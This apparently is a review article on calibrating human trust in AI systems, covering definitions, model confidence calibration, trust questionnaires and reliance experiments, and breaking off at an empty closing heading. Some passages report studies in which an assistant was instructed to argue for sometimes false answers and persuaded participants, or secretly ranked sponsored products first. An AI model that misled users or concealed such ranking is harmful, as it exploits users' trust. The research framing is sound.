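# Measuring Trust Calibration and Relationship Quality Between People and AI Systems

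## What it means for trust in an AI system to be calibrated

Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust an automated system and how much trust it warrants. Engineers and psychologists began studying it in the 1980s, as computerised decision aids spread and concern grew about the safety of nuclear power plants. Researchers have since studied it in AI systems that advise on medical, legal and personal questions. People miss a system's errors when they trust it too much and lose useful help when they trust it too little.

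### Trust, trustworthiness, reliability and reliance

Suppose a doctor reads chest scans with the help of a diagnostic program, and the program gives the correct finding on 80 of every 100 scans in the hospital's test set. The program's reliability is how often it performs correctly on a stated set of tasks, in this case 80%. Its trustworthiness includes every property that would justify trusting it, such as competence on this hospital's patients and suitable aims. *Update Opacity* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI systems that change over time, notes that European policy also counts transparency, privacy, accountability and human oversight as part of trustworthiness. Trust is the doctor's attitude towards the program before anyone knows whether the finding is right. Reliance is the doctor's observable choice to sign off the program's finding or overrule it.

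AI researchers most often use a definition of trust that comes from a review of research on automation, according to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025). That review, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent may be a machine or another person.

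Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, while other scholars had defined it as an expectation, an intention or an act. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper on trust between colleagues that much of the later research builds on, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Lee and See placed trust one step earlier, in a sequence where beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes the intention to use the system, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent action, as when a doctor trusts a program that reads scans but doesn't open it because starting it takes longer than reading the scan. Defining trust as use would misclassify this doctor as distrustful, and would confuse trust with workload, time pressure and self-confidence.

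Conversely, people sometimes have to rely on a system that they do not trust highly (Raees and Papangelis, 2026, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*). *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews in which students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI because it was available at any hour, anonymous and free of judgement. If convenience and privacy drive this reliance, making the AI more accurate may do little to reduce it. Interviews cannot establish how common the pattern is, but they give reason to doubt that counting how often people accept advice is a good measure of trust.

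Under this definition, trust requires both uncertainty and vulnerability. A doctor who can plainly see a broken rib has no need to trust a program that agrees. If a wrong finding could harm nobody, the doctor could accept it without trusting the program. Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2021) add in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that the person has to perceive the risk as both unwelcome and possible. They conclude that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. They judged that only two or three of the datasets in ERASER, a collection of language datasets for research on explanations, demanded enough effort and had high enough stakes for the question to be meaningful.

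Predictability is not enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a superior who always punishes anyone who brings bad news. Subordinates can predict this behaviour perfectly, so they will not risk bringing bad news.

### The grounds of trust

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of proposed reasons for trusting someone to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a colleague may deserve trust with an analysis but not with an important customer. Benevolence is how much the trusted party wants to do good for the person who trusts it, apart from any benefit to itself. Integrity means holding to principles that that person finds acceptable.

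They illustrate this with a junior employee choosing a mentor. An able and honest manager with no attachment to the employee might use a mistake the employee confided to benefit the company at the employee's expense. A well-meaning manager who does not know how the company works could do real damage to the employee's career. A lack of any one of the grounds can therefore undermine trust, although the authors do not say how low each can fall before trust fails.

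Lee and See matched these grounds to features of machines, which they called performance, process and purpose.

| Between people | In a machine | What it concerns | In the case of the diagnostic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | What the system does | Its record on scans like this one |
| Integrity | Process | How the system works | Whether its method suits this kind of patient |
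| Benevolence | Purpose | Why its makers built it | Whether they built it to catch disease early or to cut costs |

The first row applies to machines fairly easily, but the other two do not. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, observe that benevolence and integrity fit awkwardly with software that is not an agent. Lee and See (2004) addressed this difficulty by arguing that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, and that people tend to attribute motives to machines anyway, especially when the machines speak. Conversational AI encourages people to do this far more than the plant controllers of that time did, and researchers now study whether a system appears to share the user's priorities as a topic in its own right.

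The grounds for trust matter for calibration because trust that rests on only one of them can be volatile. In research on human relationships that Lee and See review, trust based on an understanding of the other party's motives proved less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. Similarly, a doctor who knows only the program's score has little other reason to trust it after a week of poor performance.

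### Calibration, over-trust and under-trust

The failures that drew researchers to the subject involved both too much trust in automation and too little. Lee and See open with the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

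*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of calibration to Muir, who in 1987 proposed a model for calibrating users' trust in decision aids. In 1994, Bauhs and Cooke found that information about a system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. The same year, Lee and Moray defined calibration as it is still understood, as the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and the automation's capabilities.

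On this account, trust is calibrated when its level matches the system's trustworthiness. Too much trust, or over-trust, leads to misuse, and too little, or under-trust, leads to disuse. Lee and See called under-trust "distrust", but many later researchers use that word for an active expectation that a system will fail, which is appropriate when the system is unreliable.

A match on average is not enough. Suppose the diagnostic program is right on 95% of rib fractures and 65% of early tumours, and the doctor sees equal numbers of each. Overall it is right 80% of the time. A doctor who trusts it at the 80% level on every scan looks perfectly calibrated, and yet under-trusts it on fractures and over-trusts it on tumours, where an error may cost a life. Lee and See therefore added further requirements:

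- **Resolution:** large differences in capability should produce correspondingly large differences in trust.
- **Functional specificity:** trust should attach to particular functions and modes, such as finding fractures, and not only to the system as a whole.
- **Temporal specificity:** trust should follow changes in capability as they happen, for instance after a software update or a change of scanner.

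People can meet at least the second of these to some degree. Lee and See review experiments with simulated plants in which a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent controllers.

Jacovi and colleagues extend the point about differences by imagining a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation revealed that its correct answers cluster in one recognisable type of case, users could sensibly trust it on that type, even though its accuracy had not changed. They conclude that trust that a model is correct is really trust that users can see what separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

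Calibrated trust differs from good reliance, though researchers often treat them as the same thing. Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of appropriate trust, and Benk and Sokol (2026) observe in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way. Over-reliance means following wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, so both concern single decisions. If a program's findings are right 80% of the time, a doctor who trusts it to exactly that degree and accepts every finding will still follow 20 wrong ones in every 100. Accepting every finding may still be sensible if the doctor would make more mistakes working alone.

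### Warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues define trust in an AI system as warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Two doctors might both trust an AI program at the right level, one because of its record and the other because its interface looks expensive. The first doctor's trust is warranted, but the second's is unwarranted. An expensive-looking interface often comes with a good model, since a large budget pays for both, but it does not make the model accurate.

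To test whether trust is calibrated, researchers measure a person's trust, change the system's real quality by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right, and then measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. If the program's accuracy fell to 60%, the first doctor would trust it less, while the second would trust it as much as before.

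A trustworthy system can therefore receive unwarranted trust. Nothing goes wrong while the system stays good, and simply comparing trust with accuracy would not reveal the problem. Trust can also be warranted but too high, a case that gets less attention. A doctor whose trust rose and fell with the program's accuracy but always stood well above it would pass the causal test and still over-trust the program. Jacovi and colleagues mention "calibrated" as another name for warranted trust, but calibration and warrant are different conditions, and a user needs both.

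Trust in an AI system can be warranted in two ways. A person may understand how the system reasons and find that it reasons as it should, much as a patient trusts a physician who cites respectable studies. Or the person may rely on the system's past results, as a patient trusts a physician known for correct diagnoses. Even a high test score gives poor grounds for trust if the test set does not resemble the patients the system will be used for. Jacovi and colleagues also insist on stating what the system is trusted to do, which they call the contract. For example, a program can deserve trust to find tumours but not to keep patients' records private.

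### Calibrated trust and calibrated models

Machine-learning researchers use "calibration" to describe a property of the model alone. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Many current models are miscalibrated. The audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that commercial models were over-confident on average, more so on hard tasks, and under-confident on the easiest ones.

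The gap between estimated and actual success was much wider on open problems in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose conjectures it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled about 10%. Choosing problems with high estimates also selects for overestimates, which explains some of the gap but can hardly explain one this large. The most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated, so greater accuracy does not guarantee better calibration.

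A user's trust can be well calibrated even when the model is not. For example, a doctor may have learned to read a program's "98%" as roughly 82%. People can also misjudge a model whose own confidence is more accurate than theirs. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read those answers and the accompanying explanations. The people's confidence was less accurate, and on multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

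### From a single decision to a relationship

The doctor example has so far involved one scan at a time. Someone who uses the same system every day also has a relationship with it, including a history, feelings and expectations that a single act of reliance need not involve. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that depends on how much the person trusted the system before. In the studies they review, people who first used a system when it was unreliable trusted it less even after it improved. They also regard trust as ultimately an emotional response that reasoning influences but does not control. Haritz and colleagues similarly distinguish cognitive trust, based on evidence of performance, from affective trust, based on emotional response and a sense of being cared for.

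Expectations also change over time. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most at the start of a working relationship, when people know each other mainly by reputation, and that benevolence matters more as they deal with each other directly. The order can differ with machines. Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators read a description of the automation's purpose, began with something like faith in it, and only later formed a view of how dependable it was.

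Relationships with machines also lack the symmetry of human ones, in which each party is aware of the other's trust and behaves accordingly. Lee and See describe a 2000 experiment in which Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant and decide whether to hand over control of a pump. All participants had the same automatic controller, but some believed it was another person. Only these participants' decisions depended on how they thought the other party saw them.

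Calibration is harder to define in a long relationship. Benk and Sokol argue that it presupposes a known right answer, a stable benchmark and a settled choice of options. Reading a chest scan comes close to meeting those conditions, but they give an example that does not. A hiker follows a tool's correct advice about which path is shorter, finds no shelter on it when a storm breaks, and is hurt. Distance was not the most important difference between the paths. The benchmark may also change over months of use, because an AI system can alter the beliefs, preferences and goals by which its user judges whether it has helped.

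## Questionnaires that measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. The most popular is the Trust in Automation Scale, a list of 12 statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for the automated systems of that time. Later researchers have tested it far more thoroughly than its creators did and found problems that also affect many other trust questionnaires.

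### How researchers build and test a scale

A scale is a set of questions or statements, called items, whose answers researchers combine into a score. Any single answer contains some error. For example, a doctor who rates a diagnostic program as "dependable" may be thinking of how rarely it crashes rather than how reliable its findings are. Averaging the answers to several items reduces this error, as long as the items all concern the same thing.

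Internal consistency is the extent to which people's answers to the items go together. Psychologists treat it as one kind of reliability, but it is a property of the questionnaire and has nothing to do with the reliability of the AI system. They usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with equal spread and an average correlation of *r* between them,

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

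A correlation of 1 means that two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one rises exactly as the other falls. If the average correlation between items, *r*, is 0.5, alpha is 0.75 for three items and 0.92 for twelve, so researchers can raise alpha just by adding items. In their review of trust questionnaires, *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, Razin and Feigh (2023) recommend an alpha of at least 0.7 for an experimental scale and 0.8 for an established one. They warn that a value above about 0.95 suggests that the items repeat one another.

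A scale can have a high alpha even when it measures more than one thing. For example, suppose five of a scale's 12 items correlate at 0.7 with one another, the other seven do the same, and the two groups are uncorrelated. The scale then measures two unrelated things, but its alpha is 0.85.

Factor analysis can detect such groups by finding a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that could account for the correlations between items. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. In exploratory factor analysis, researchers use the answers to determine how the items group. In confirmatory factor analysis, they specify a grouping in advance and check how closely the correlations it implies match those in the answers.

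A questionnaire can give consistent results and still be wrong, so it also needs validity, which means that it measures what it is meant to measure. It has convergent validity if its scores correlate with things that should accompany trust, such as a general willingness to trust machines. It has predictive validity if its scores predict something that trust should influence, such as whether people intend to use the system. Researchers also check that scores rise when they improve the system.

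### From words to the Trust in Automation Scale

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), the technical report behind the scale, criticizes earlier questionnaires for relying on their designers' theories of trust. Jian and colleagues wanted to start from what people mean by the word.

The researchers began with 138 words from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of English or linguistics judged whether each word was related to trust, and wrote descriptions of trust and distrust that supplied more words. The researchers then dropped words that the students found irrelevant or ambiguous, which left 96. They kept words from earlier questionnaires regardless, including "familiarity", which the students had rated as unrelated to trust.

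Next, 120 people rated how closely each of the 96 words related to trust or to distrust. Some considered trust in general, some trust between people, and some trust in automated systems. Words with high ratings for trust had low ratings for distrust, with a correlation of −0.95 or −0.96 in every case. The team concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The correlation concerns the meanings of words, averaged over people who were not judging any particular system. A person can find a system honest in one respect and deceptive in another, even though "honesty" and "deception" have opposite meanings.

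Finally, 30 people rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs of 30 of the words. The team used cluster analysis to group the words that people judged similar, then turned the groups for automated systems into 12 statements. "Lie", "cheat", "phony" and four similar words became "The system is deceptive". "Familiarity" formed its own group and became "I am familiar with the system".

In a 2025 review for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires at George Mason University, experts found that the published scale met 6 of 13 criteria for sound construction. The developers had tested words, but the scale consists of statements, and they did not report how they turned the words into statements. They also did not report any measure of internal consistency or any test of validity. Other researchers did this work after the scale was in use.

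### Two ways of scoring the same answers

People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust and seven express trust. Many researchers compute one score, as in the original paper. They reverse the distrust answers by subtracting each from 8, then average all 12 answers. Others average the distrust and trust answers separately, without reversing any.

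The choice can matter a lot. Suppose two doctors fill in the scale for the same diagnostic program. Doctor A has used the program for a year and found that it is excellent on fractures but gives wrong answers about early tumours with high confidence. Doctor B started using it this morning.

| Statement | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| The system is deceptive | 5 | 1 |
| The system behaves in an underhanded manner | 3 | 1 |
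| I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output | 6 | 2 |
| I am wary of the system | 6 | 4 |
| The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome | 5 | 2 |
| I am confident in the system | 5 | 3 |
| The system provides security | 4 | 3 |
| The system has integrity | 4 | 3 |
| The system is dependable | 5 | 3 |
| The system is reliable | 5 | 3 |
| I can trust the system | 5 | 4 |
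| I am familiar with the system | 7 | 1 |
| *Distrust score (first five)* | *5.0* | *2.0* |
| *Trust score (last seven)* | *5.0* | *2.9* |
| *Single score (distrust reversed)* | *4.2* | *4.2* |

The two doctors get the same single score, but separate scores for trust and distrust show that Doctor A both trusts and distrusts the program, while Doctor B has little basis for either. A hospital would want to treat them differently, because Doctor B needs experience with the program or information about its record, whereas Doctor A's attitude may already suit the program.

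Scharowski and colleagues argue that high trust combined with high distrust is often the best attitude towards general-purpose AI. In their example, a person lets a chatbot write poems but always checks the scientific references it provides. This fits the requirement that trust should attach to particular functions. It also suggests a third approach of asking about each function separately. Doctor A might then report high trust and low distrust for fractures and the reverse for tumours, and a single score for each function would lose much less information.

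Researchers still combine the two kinds of answer into one score. *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task* (2026) used a different trust questionnaire, reverse-scored its three items about risk and caution, and added them to the total. The study scored positive and negative attitudes to AI separately because its attitude questionnaire has two subscales.

### One dimension or two

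Scharowski and colleagues tested the single score directly. They showed 1,485 people in the United States two short videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI performed well in one video and failed in the other. The failing chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, participants filled in the scale, with "AI" in place of "system".

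The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis to compare a one-factor model with one that had separate factors for trust and distrust. They judged fit mainly by three indices. RMSEA and SRMR measure, in different ways, how far the correlations a model predicts are from the observed ones, so lower values are better. CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which all the items are unrelated, and its best value is 1.

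| Index | Threshold | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | at most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | at least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |

A one-factor model missed all three fit thresholds. A two-factor model met two of them, but its RMSEA was still well above the limit, so its fit is acceptable rather than good. Trust and distrust scores both differed greatly depending on the AI's behaviour. For the chatbot, average trust was 4.57 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it failed, while average distrust was 2.31 when it answered correctly and 4.81 when it failed.

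The trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70. Scharowski and colleagues contrast this with the −0.95 in the original work, but the two figures measure different things, since the older one compares words and the newer one compares people's answers about an AI. Even −0.70 overstates how closely the attitudes are related in individuals, because the videos in which the AI failed both lowered trust and raised distrust, which strengthened the correlation across the whole sample. The published means and standard deviations imply a correlation nearer −0.5 among people who watched the same video.

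McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* that the 12-item scale is a valid measure of trust in AI. They ran two studies of 270 people each, in which each participant read a short story about one AI application. In the first study, the application performed either well or badly, for example by recommending a phone plan with good or poor reception. The second study varied integrity, with the assistant either ranking plans by quality or putting sponsored ones at the top without saying so.

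The single score passed most of the tests. It was 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better version of every application, and its alpha was 0.94. It correlated with people's general tendency to trust machines, although in the first study it did so consistently only when the application performed well. It mostly did not correlate with their tendency to trust other people, which suggests that the two tendencies are distinct.

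The score also predicted whether people intended to follow the application's recommendations. In the first study, age, gender, education, general trust tendencies and the version of the story together explained between 35% and 64% of the variation in intentions, depending on the application. Adding the trust score raised this to between 73% and 88%. These figures probably overstate how well the scale predicts intentions. Participants had only read about the application, and they stated their intentions right after answering the trust items, so some of the agreement may reflect a wish to be consistent. People may also not act on their intentions, and trust scores are often only weakly linked to behavior.

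McGrath and colleagues also found two factors when they examined the structure of the answers. The item "I am wary of the system" loaded on both factors in the first study, but in the second the model fitted better when that item was grouped with the distrust items. They never fitted a model with one factor, so their results cannot show that one factor would be enough.

The teams therefore agree about the data but not about how to score the questionnaire. McGrath and colleagues kept the single score partly because its high internal consistency (alpha) suggested that the items measure something similar. This is a weak reason, since a scale that measures two unrelated things can still have a high alpha. Their better reason was that trust and distrust may both belong to a broader attitude. A single score could then measure that attitude, much as an average mathematics mark covers both algebra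 and geometry.

Scharowski and colleagues advise strongly against the single score, but they did not test whether it predicts anything worse than two scores do. Both teams used AI systems that behaved either well or badly, which pushes trust and distrust in opposite directions. A single score loses little information in that situation, but it loses the most when a system is good at some things and bad at others, like Doctor A. Because calibration is largely about such systems, two scores are the safer choice for studying it.

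### Does the wording create the second dimension?

All five distrust statements are negative and all seven trust statements are positive, so the two factors could reflect how people respond to negative wording instead of a real difference between trust and distrust. Questionnaire designers mix positive and negative items to counter the habit of agreeing with everything. Razin and Feigh note that this mixture can create an apparent second dimension, and they advise caution about factors that differ only in whether their items are positive or negative.

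*Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), a Chinese survey, used a six-item questionnaire to measure people's tendency to trust automated technology. Two items were meant to measure belief in the technology's competence, one worded positively and the other a reversed item about wariness. Answers to the two barely correlated. The wording may have confused people, or they may have been wary of technology they considered competent. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

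McGrath and colleagues and Scharowski and colleagues both acknowledge that wording might explain their results. But Scharowski and colleagues also point to evidence that trust and distrust really are different. Positive emotions correlated more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17), and negative emotions correlated more strongly with distrust (0.46) than with trust (−0.32). If distrust were simply the reverse of trust, the two correlations for each kind of emotion would differ only in sign.

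Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, analysed 503 completed questionnaires from 91 people who had worked with autonomous agents in US Army simulations. They found two related factors, trust and distrust, as Spain and colleagues had in 2008 with 60 students. In one of the simulations, the trust score correlated with the agent's perceived reliability in all four experimental conditions, but the distrust score did so in only one. That simulation had 20 participants, so the evidence for this difference is weak.

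They also argue that separate scores gave them more insight into the same 20 people. The single score was significantly lower when participants had to complete the agent's reasoning themselves than when the agent completed it. With separate scores, the fall in trust just missed statistical significance and distrust did not change significantly. The paper stresses that the gap between trust and distrust varied across conditions, but the single score already measures nearly the same gap.

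A better test would vary wording and content independently. If people answered "I have no confidence in the system" much as they answer "The system is deceptive", wording would be the more likely explanation for the two factors. If they instead answered it as the reverse of "I am confident in the system", trust and distrust would seem to be separate dimensions. Until such a test is done, the repeated finding of two factors justifies reporting two scores but does not prove that trust and distrust are separate attitudes.

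The familiarity item is a problem under either scoring method. In the studies by McGrath and colleagues, it correlated with the rest of the scale at only 0.33 to 0.39, the lowest of any item, and Wright and colleagues suggest rewording it or testing the scale without it. People can distrust a system because they know it well. Without this item, Doctor A's trust score would fall from 5.0 to 4.7.

### Short scales and single questions

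Trust changes as people use a system, so researchers often want to measure it repeatedly. Asking 12 questions after every decision would interrupt the task and might change how people behave. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers typically give the full scale only after a block of trials or at the end.

McGrath and colleagues developed a three-item version for this purpose. The items cover whether the person has confidence in the system, finds it reliable and can trust it. They chose these items because they correlated most strongly with the rest of the scale and with people's intentions. They then tested the short version using only the phone-plan assistant, with 182 people given the stories about good and bad performance and 180 given the stories about integrity. About half of each group answered the short version and half the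 full one.

The short version separated the good assistant from the bad one at least as well as the full scale did. In the performance study, it averaged 2.66 for the bad assistant and 5.22 for the good one, while the full scale averaged 3.45 and 5.05. The two versions predicted intentions about equally well.

The short version's alpha was 0.97, above the level at which Razin and Feigh suspect redundancy. With only three items, this means that people gave almost the same answer to each, so the scale is precise but narrow. It contains no distrust items, so it would give Doctor A a score of 5 and miss that doctor's suspicion.

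McGrath and colleagues infer from the integrity study that the short version is also sensitive to a system's honesty, although none of its items mentions honesty. But in the story about the dishonest assistant, the customer also ended up with a plan that cost more than necessary, so participants may have marked the assistant down for its poor recommendation. A fairer test would use a story in which the assistant is dishonest but the customer still gets the best plan.

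Kohn and colleagues found that researchers most often made their own measures, typically a single question asking how much the person trusts the system. Some studies use a 100-point scale or slider for the answer. In another method, people report only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since they were last asked, which they can do with little interruption.

Researchers cannot calculate internal consistency from a single question, even one answered on a finely marked slider. Razin and Feigh cite Körber, who found that single-question measures vary a lot when people answer them repeatedly and noted that these measures cannot explain why someone trusts a system. If a person's rating moves from 60 to 50, the researcher cannot easily tell whether trust changed or the difference is error. Single questions are most useful for tracking the average trust of many people over time,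 because errors in individual answers then partly cancel out.

### Skewed answers and altered items

A scale can rank people correctly and still give scores that are too high. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the original Trust in Automation Scale skews responses towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. Two possible sources of the bias are the order of the items, since all five distrust statements come before the trust statements, and the greater number of trust statements.

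An upward bias matters little when an experiment compares two groups using the same questionnaire, because it affects both. It matters much more when someone interprets a score on its own. An average of 5 out of 7 does not show that people trust a system too much, or even that they trust it more than they distrust it. To judge calibration, researchers need some other way to compare trust with reliability.

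Many researchers also change the items. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the questionnaires they use, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Even small changes can matter, because the term for a technology affects how people judge it. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines how researchers have adapted the scale, warns that changing the components of a validated measure can easily undermine it.

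Scharowski and colleagues used the word "AI" in the items and found the same two groups of items that earlier researchers had found with "system", so the structure of the scale appears to be the same with either word. But they did not give some participants the old wording and others the new, so their results do not show whether the word "AI" raises or lowers scores. It is therefore risky to compare a score from an AI study with one from the older automation literature.

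### The number of scales

Differences between questionnaires make such comparisons even harder. Kohn and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2020 and found 30 ways of measuring trust in automation, including behavioural and physiological measures. Sixteen relied on self-reports. Razin and Feigh examined 173 experiments up to June 2021 and identified 62 different questionnaires. A third of the experiments used a questionnaire that the researchers had developed themselves.

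Researchers have developed trust questionnaires faster than they have tested them. Razin and Feigh found no analysis of consistency or validity for 24% of the 62 questionnaires, and only Cronbach's alpha for another 24%. Only 17% of the questionnaires that treat trust as a single factor had at least some evidence of both consistency and validity, compared with 54% of those with several factors.

Trust questionnaires may differ less than they appear to. Razin and Feigh compared the better-tested ones item by item and sorted their many differently named parts into ten factors. They take this as a sign that researchers are converging on a shared understanding of trust. However, questionnaire writers often borrow items from one another, so agreement between questionnaires is not strong evidence that this understanding is correct.

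Kohn and colleagues also point out that many questionnaires mix trust with the beliefs that lead to it. They sorted the measures using the model of Mayer and colleagues, which separates trust from beliefs about ability, benevolence and integrity. "The system is reliable" states a belief about the system's trustworthiness, whereas "I can trust the system" is closer to trust itself. A doctor could believe that a program is reliable and still feel unable to trust it with a patient's life, and averaging the two answers would hide the difference.

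### Scales that separate competence from moral trust

Several questionnaires measure different reasons for trust separately. Kohn and colleagues describe one of them, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which Malle and Ullman designed to measure trust in robots. Its 16 items cover performance trust (how well the machine does its job) and moral trust (qualities such as integrity). People can mark any item as not applicable.

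The "not applicable" option addresses a difficulty with older scales. People filling in the Trust in Automation Scale must rate whether the system is deceptive and has integrity, even if it is a simple alarm. Someone who thinks the question makes no sense must still choose a number, and a 1 for "has integrity" then looks like a harsh judgement. With the newer measure, the share of people who mark the moral items as not applicable also indicates how many think the machine can't be honest or dishonest.

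Other scales divide trust differently. Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire, which has almost the same name as the older scale, contains 19 items on competence, understanding, familiarity, the developers' intentions, and trust itself. Asking about the developers' intentions avoids attributing motives to software. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), Körber reported tests of consistency and validity but added two items after the analysis, so those tests do not cover the final version. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) presents a nine-item scale from defence research that covers how well people understand a system and how well they think it performs, but not moral trust.

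Recent questionnaires about AI again use the grounds for trust that Mayer and colleagues proposed. *The Influence of Prior Perception, Attitude, and Immediate Knowledge of AI* (2026), a study of adolescents' job preferences, used ten items on competence, benevolence and integrity, such as "My AI is truthful in its dealings with me". A three-factor model fitted the answers very well (RMSEA 0.05, CFI 0.99). This supports scoring the three grounds separately, although a model with fewer factors might fit nearly as well.

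*Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* (2025) states that no scale of trust in AI is universally accepted, and combines items from earlier scales. It separates "functionality trust", the belief that AI performs its tasks well, from "human-like trust", which includes the belief that AI "cares about our well-being". Human-like trust also includes "reliability", which in this paper covers keeping promises. Mayer and colleagues would probably have called that integrity, and engineers use "reliability" to mean something else. Two studies can therefore report opposite findings about "reliability" because they measured different things.

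Separate scores also clarify what calibration would require. Researchers can compare people's belief in an AI system's competence with its results on a set of tasks, but no test score can serve as a benchmark for the belief that the system is honest or means well. To judge whether that belief is too strong, researchers need evidence about what the system's makers built it to do and how it behaves when their interests differ from the user's.

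## Measuring reliance from people's decisions

To measure reliance from decisions rather than questionnaires, researchers give people cases with known answers, offer them an AI system's advice and record what they decide. The results depend heavily on which cases the researchers include in the denominator. In the worked example below, the same 100 decisions give an over-reliance rate of 17%, 50% or 75%.

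### Answer, advice, answer again

Most experiments follow a procedure that psychologists developed to study advice between people, called the judge-advisor system. With a doctor and a diagnostic program, it would run as follows:

1. The doctor looks at a scan and gives a first answer, often with a confidence rating.
2. The program shows its own answer, sometimes with an explanation.
3. The doctor gives a final answer, which may differ from the first.
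4. In some experiments, the doctor then learns the correct answer.

In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of 22 studies used this procedure. Four studies, including two of those 20, showed the advice from the start.

Unless people give an answer before seeing the advice, researchers cannot tell whether it influenced them or they already agreed with it. If a doctor and a program both report a tumour, the program may have persuaded the doctor, or the doctor may have seen the tumour unaided. A separate group working without the program would show how much the advice changes answers on average, but not which answers it changes. Records of everyday use have the same problem. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that logs of conversations with AI show what users say next, but mostly not what they believe or later decide.

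Asking for a first answer may also change the behaviour researchers want to measure. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, suggest that people who have already answered may see the advice differently in relation to their own performance. The order of the steps also affects the accuracy of the final decisions, and Cabitza and Campagner found that no single order was best in all the medical tasks they studied. Results from the two-answer procedure may therefore not apply to a hospital where the program's finding appears as soon as the scan opens.

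Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, also had people answer twice, but replaced the advice with a conversation. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer, which was sometimes false.

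People who are unsure may change their answer even if the advice has no effect on them. Jones and colleagues therefore estimated how often a participant would switch by chance. For a person whose confidence in the first answer is *c*, on a scale from 0 to 1, they used

chance of switching = (1 − *c*) / 2

By chance, a person with no confidence in their answer would switch half the time, and a person who was certain would never switch. In the first experiment, the last conversation was about a question on which the participant had little confidence, and the chance rate averaged 40%. An assistant that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still persuaded 61% of participants. A later experiment ended with a question that the participant had answered correctly and with high confidence. A similar assistant persuaded only 21% of participants, against a chance rate of about 3%, and the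 difference just missed statistical significance.

A switching rate therefore means little unless we know how confident people were beforehand. The chance formula is itself an assumption, but asking some participants the same question twice without advice would measure the chance rate directly.

### One hundred scans

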